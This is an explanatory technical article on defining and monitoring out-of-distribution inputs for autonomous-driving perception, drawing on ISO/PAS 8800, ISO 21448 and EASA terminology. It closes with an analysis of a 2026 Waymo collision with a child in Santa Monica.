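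A car has to respond when the monitor flags a frame, but it can't make an emergency stop each time because false alarms would be too frequent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution frames, the monitor rejects the other 5%, or about 5,400 an hour, even if nothing unusual happens. That is one every two-thirds of a second on average. To reduce this to one false alarm an hour, the threshold would have to accept about 99.999% of in-distribution frames, and the monitor would then miss many more of the unusual ones.

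Correct flags would be hard to find among the false ones. Suppose a crate is in view for three seconds during the hour, and the monitor flags 95% of those 90 frames. It would give about 86 correct flags and 5,400 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

Requiring several flagged frames in a row, such as ten, would eliminate almost all false warnings only if frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next as well. If false alarms came in runs of three seconds, the 5,400 flagged frames would form 60 runs, and the car would still get a false warning every minute. Waiting for ten frames also delays the response, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres in that time.

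Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor reports a problem, and that the fallback must not create new hazards. Their drone should not make an emergency landing on a busy road, and a car should not stop in the fast lane of a motorway. After a single flag, the car could reasonably save the frame for later labelling or check another sensor. If flags persist, it could slow down and increase its following distance. Once it has evidence that it can no longer see the road well enough to drive, it could hand over control or pull over.

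## Writing the definition down and keeping it current

How a car should respond to an out-of-distribution flag depends on what the flag means, which depends on many decisions that different people have made. Engineers who join the project later and assessors who judge its safety need those decisions in one place. A record with seven entries is enough if two people who apply it separately to the same image reach the same verdict.

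### Seven entries

The list can borrow from an example from the British standards body BSI. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) develops a traffic sign detector for UK roads following ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles. He has to make many of the decisions needed to define OOD data, although that isn't his aim.

1. **Purpose.** "To detect OOD images" is too vague. One engineer could build a fog monitor and another a lost-cargo monitor, and both would have done what the record asks. Hawkins starts from what the car needs, which is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
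2. **Reference distribution.** "The training data" leaves open which files and labels the team means, so two people may compare an image with different references. Hawkins begins with about 52,000 German images. He then removes signs that don't apply in the UK, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed limit signs. The collection before these changes and the collection after them are different references, and each needs its own version number.
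3. **Unit judged.** "5% false alarms" could refer to pixels, images, sequences or whole sets. If it refers to images, the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary frame in 20. If it refers to pixels, it could wrongly flag about 105,000 pixels in every frame.
4. **Kind of difference.** If the entry is "anything unusual", a detector that reacts to a new camera gets credit for recognising bad weather. The entry should name the change, such as fog or new classes.
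5. **Measure and threshold.** Hawkins grades fog as none, low, medium or high, and reports that his detector meets its target up to 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze. Neither scale gives visibility in metres, so nobody can tell on a real road when the car has passed the limit. This entry also needs a rule for the right answer that is separate from the detector's score.
6. **Test data.** "Tested on foggy images" could mean the same artificial fog that the team used to set the threshold, and the result would then be too good. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the final test set. They add combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.
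7. **Known exclusions.** If this entry is blank, readers will assume that the monitor covers everything. An exclusion should also name whatever handles the case instead. Hawkins suggests that a separate step could reject images with dead pixels before they reach the network, which would deal with image G.

The fifth entry must also name the network. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and applied the same detectors to each. On images of random noise, the ODIN detector had an AUROC of 95% with one network and 6% with another. A team that had changed its network could not rely on a record that contained only "ODIN" and a threshold.

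For a monitor that protects the Cityscapes network in fog, the completed record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell the driving system when fog makes the segmentation too unreliable for normal speed |
| Reference distribution | Dry daytime streets in central Europe from spring to autumn, represented by the 2,975 finely labelled Cityscapes training images (version 1, with a stored list of files and labels) |
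| Unit judged | One whole image |
| Kind of difference | Covariate shift due to fog |
| Measure and threshold | OOD if visibility is below 150 metres, which an instrument measures on test drives. The detector uses the density of features from a named backbone, and its threshold accepts 95% of the validation images |
| Test data | Real foggy drives, plus clear drives on the same routes with the same camera; artificial fog for tuning only |
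| Known exclusions | Unknown objects, familiar objects in dangerous places, sensor faults, darkness, rain, snow and other regions |

The 150-metre limit is only an example. In the fog tests by Schmidt and colleagues, both segmentation networks lost about seven points of mean IoU as visibility fell from 600 to 150 metres, and a team might decide not to accept a larger loss.

Of the eight images, only C is OOD under this record. D also shows a street outside the reference distribution, but the record excludes other regions, so a monitor that accepts D has not made an error.

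### Eight images under four definitions

A team with another purpose would reach other verdicts. The table applies four broader definitions to the same images:

- **Outside the dataset:** the image as a whole does not resemble the Cityscapes training images in the features of the chosen backbone.
- **Outside the ODD:** the scene breaks a condition of the ODD "German city streets in daylight, without heavy rain or snow".
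- **Unknown class:** an object on or beside the road fits none of the 19 classes. Small background objects such as bins don't count.
- **Outside the model scope:** the network misses a person or vehicle, or gives an unknown object on the road a known label.

We assume all images except D come from German cities. An asterisk marks a verdict that needs a further assumption, which follows in brackets.

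| Image | Outside the dataset | Outside the ODD | Unknown class | Outside the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new city | In* (a close resemblance is enough) | In | In | In* (the network finds all road users) |
| B, light fog | In* (light fog barely changes the features) | In* (the ODD allows fog) | In | In* (the network finds all road users) |
| C, dense fog | OOD* (the features respond to fog) | In* (the ODD allows fog) | In | OOD* (the fog hides a road user) |
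| D, street in India | OOD | OOD | OOD* (auto-rickshaws are present and have no class) | OOD* (as for unknown class) |
| E, crate | In* (the crate is too small to matter) | In | OOD | OOD |
| F, tree in the road | In* (the features ignore the tree's position) | In | In | In* (the network finds all road users) |
| G, dead part of the sensor | OOD* (the block is large enough) | In | In | OOD* (the block hides a road user) |
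| H, child behind a car | In | In | In | In* (the network finds the child) |

Half of the 32 verdicts need an assumption. The team would not need most of the assumptions under model scope if it ran the network on the images and compared the output with labels. The fog verdicts under the ODD need assumptions because "without heavy rain or snow" does not mention fog. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the standard for describing an ODD, addresses this problem with included, excluded and conditional items and objective boundaries. For example, "Excluded: visibility below 150 metres" would put C outside the ODD and B inside it.

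F and H are in-distribution under all four definitions, so a team that worries about them needs a separate requirement for how the car drives.

### What safety documents mean by the term

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines OOD data in the glossary of its 2024 guidance on machine learning as data "sampled from a different distribution than the one of the training data set". The glossary also gives separate meanings to several related terms. The examples in the last column apply these terms to the Cityscapes network and the ODD above.

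| Term | EASA's meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | From a different distribution than the training set | A bright street in January |
| Out of sample | Not used in development, and met in operation | Any new frame, including A |
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | D |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it once developers add a missing parameter | C, if they add a visibility limit |
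| Edge case | A rare value of an ODD parameter | A street just after sunrise |
| Inlier | Wrongly inside the ODD because of a data error | A night frame with a daytime time stamp |

These meanings conflict with others in the literature. Ruff and colleagues define an outlier as a rare draw from the reference distribution, whereas EASA defines it as data outside the ODD. A novelty in EASA's sense indicates a fault in the description of the ODD and does not have to involve a new class.

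EASA even classifies confusion between Fahrenheit and Celsius differently from Hodge and colleagues. EASA gives a temperature in Fahrenheit that should have been in Celsius as an example of an inlier, while Hodge and colleagues list such a mix-up as a cause of covariate shift, which they treat as a source of OOD data. They also describe OOD detection as the way to find out that a system has left its ODD, but EASA uses a separate term, "outlier", for that case.

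EASA's glossary says that data from a different time, possibly under different conditions, are "likely to be out of distribution", which would cover most of the data a system receives in service. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the *same* distribution as the training set, and it places OOD cases under robustness in adverse conditions, together with deliberate attacks. An ordinary street filmed a year later could therefore fall into the same category as an attack. Stating the period and region that the reference distribution covers avoids this problem.

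EASA's definition of an ODD also covers how often each condition occurs, not only which conditions are allowed. If that definition applied to cars, a fleet could leave its ODD because fog had become three times as common, even though every foggy day was within the limits. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) lists two checks from aviation certification guidance: monitoring environmental conditions during operation, and checking that they match the training distribution. A car also needs both, because the first alone would miss the fault in image G.

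The aviation wording may change soon. EASA (2026) proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the guidance on 3 June 2026. Anyone quoting the definitions above should cite Issue 02.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Abrecht and colleagues report that clause 11 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and that clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks.

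"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which is different from OOD. Fog is a known scenario for any competent team, but dense fog is OOD relative to version 1 of the training set. The training images could also contain a dangerous arrangement of traffic that nobody has noticed. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues connect the two ideas in their 2022 paper. They treat driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard, and argue that the ISO 21448 process should lead to a requirement for an OOD monitor.

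ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification that Hawkins applies, extends ISO 21448 to the AI parts of a vehicle. An August 2024 draft from ISO has separate annex entries for "out of distribution data" and "distributional shift", which fits the distinction between judging one image and judging a whole set. ISO already lists the published edition as due for revision, so a record should also cite the edition's year.

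UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is broader. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that covers what happens when the vehicle leaves its ODD. European Union rules from 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles go further and require the system itself to detect when an ODD condition no longer holds and to respond. The effectiveness of such rules depends on how well the manufacturer has written the ODD. In the fog of image C, a car with the example ODD would have no duty to respond, because the ODD sets no limit on visibility.

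### New versions, ageing cameras and changing streets

Suppose the team adds 500 images of dense fog to the training set and retrains both the network and the detector. Image C has not changed, but it is probably in-distribution relative to version 2 of the dataset. If the detector used to flag 98% of such frames and now flags 30%, the team may have intended the drop. Someone who saw the two figures without version numbers might conclude that the detector had broken.

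The team must then reconsider the 150-metre limit. If the new network works well at 80 metres, the old limit makes the car slow down for no reason. Lowering the limit without a new test on real fog would be worse, since the extra images may have improved results only on fog like that in the images.

Changing the labels can also change which objects are unknown. If the team adds a class for loose cargo and labels the crates that used to be void, the crate in E no longer belongs to an unknown class, even though the dataset contains no new images. A version number should therefore cover the labels and the list of classes as well as the files.

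A change of camera is easy to approve without enough checking. In Hawkins's example, the camera on the target vehicle differs from the one that recorded the training images, which he accepts because the two perform comparably and produce images of the same resolution. But cameras with the same resolution can process colour very differently, and a lens can deteriorate without changing the number of pixels in the image. Driving both cameras along the same route and comparing the detector's scores would be much better evidence.

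Once cars are on the road, nobody labels most of what they record. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists three monitoring signals that work without labels: the distance between the features of new and reference images, changes in the network's confidence, and the output of OOD detectors.

The rate at which a detector flags frames can reveal a gradual change that no single frame would. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution images should flag about 50 of 1,000 ordinary frames. If the frames are far enough apart to be independent, the standard deviation is about 7. A week with 80 flags in 1,000 frames is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, which is too many to be chance.

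Comparing cars can narrow down why the rate of out-of-distribution images has risen. If the rate rises in only one car, that car's camera is the likely cause. If it rises in every car in a city and falls again after a few days, the weather probably changed. A citywide rise that lasts through all kinds of weather suggests that the streets have changed, as they did when electric scooters arrived, or that a software update has altered the images.

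Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment what the system does immediately after an alert, how they will assess its impact and how they will fix the problem. ISO/PAS 8800 covers all the later steps, from collecting field data to retraining, renewed validation and approval. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses found in operation also feed into the safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800, so a field report may change a monitor's purpose as well as its threshold.

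With little effort, the team can keep images A to H, or a few hundred like them, and store their scores and verdicts with every version. If an update changes A's verdict to OOD, the team can find out why before any car receives the update.

### A collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school.

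The scene closely resembles image H, and someone might be tempted to explain the collision by calling it OOD. To support that explanation, an investigator would need at least:

- the version of the training data in use that day, and how many scenes it contained of children emerging from behind vehicles;
- the ODD as written that day, including any conditions on school zones and drop-off times;
- recordings from all the sensors, with the system's outputs, starting several seconds before the child came into view;
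- the score of any OOD detector, with a threshold that the company had fixed before the collision, since anyone who picks a threshold afterwards can get the verdict they want;
- evidence that unfamiliar input caused the collision.

The last item is the hardest to supply. In ISO 21448, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, a triggering condition exposes a weakness in the network, the weakness produces a wrong output, and the wrong output may lead to dangerous behaviour. An unfamiliar scene could be the triggering condition, but it explains the collision only if the other steps also occurred. In their example, a network mistakes a new kind of stop sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops even though the output is wrong.

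If Waymo's account is right, the system recognised the child at once, so a wrong output did not cause the contact. The car's speed may matter more. The distance needed to brake from 17 mph to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 16². A car that started braking at the same point, and equally hard, from about 16 mph would therefore have stopped just short of where the contact happened. The speeds are approximate, but they suggest that driving slightly slower could have prevented the contact, however many similar scenes the training data contained.

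Engineers with the recordings could test the OOD explanation in a simulator. They would keep the positions and speeds the same and replace the street, the SUV and the child with ones that are common in the training data. If the simulated car still hit the child, unfamiliar images would not be the cause.
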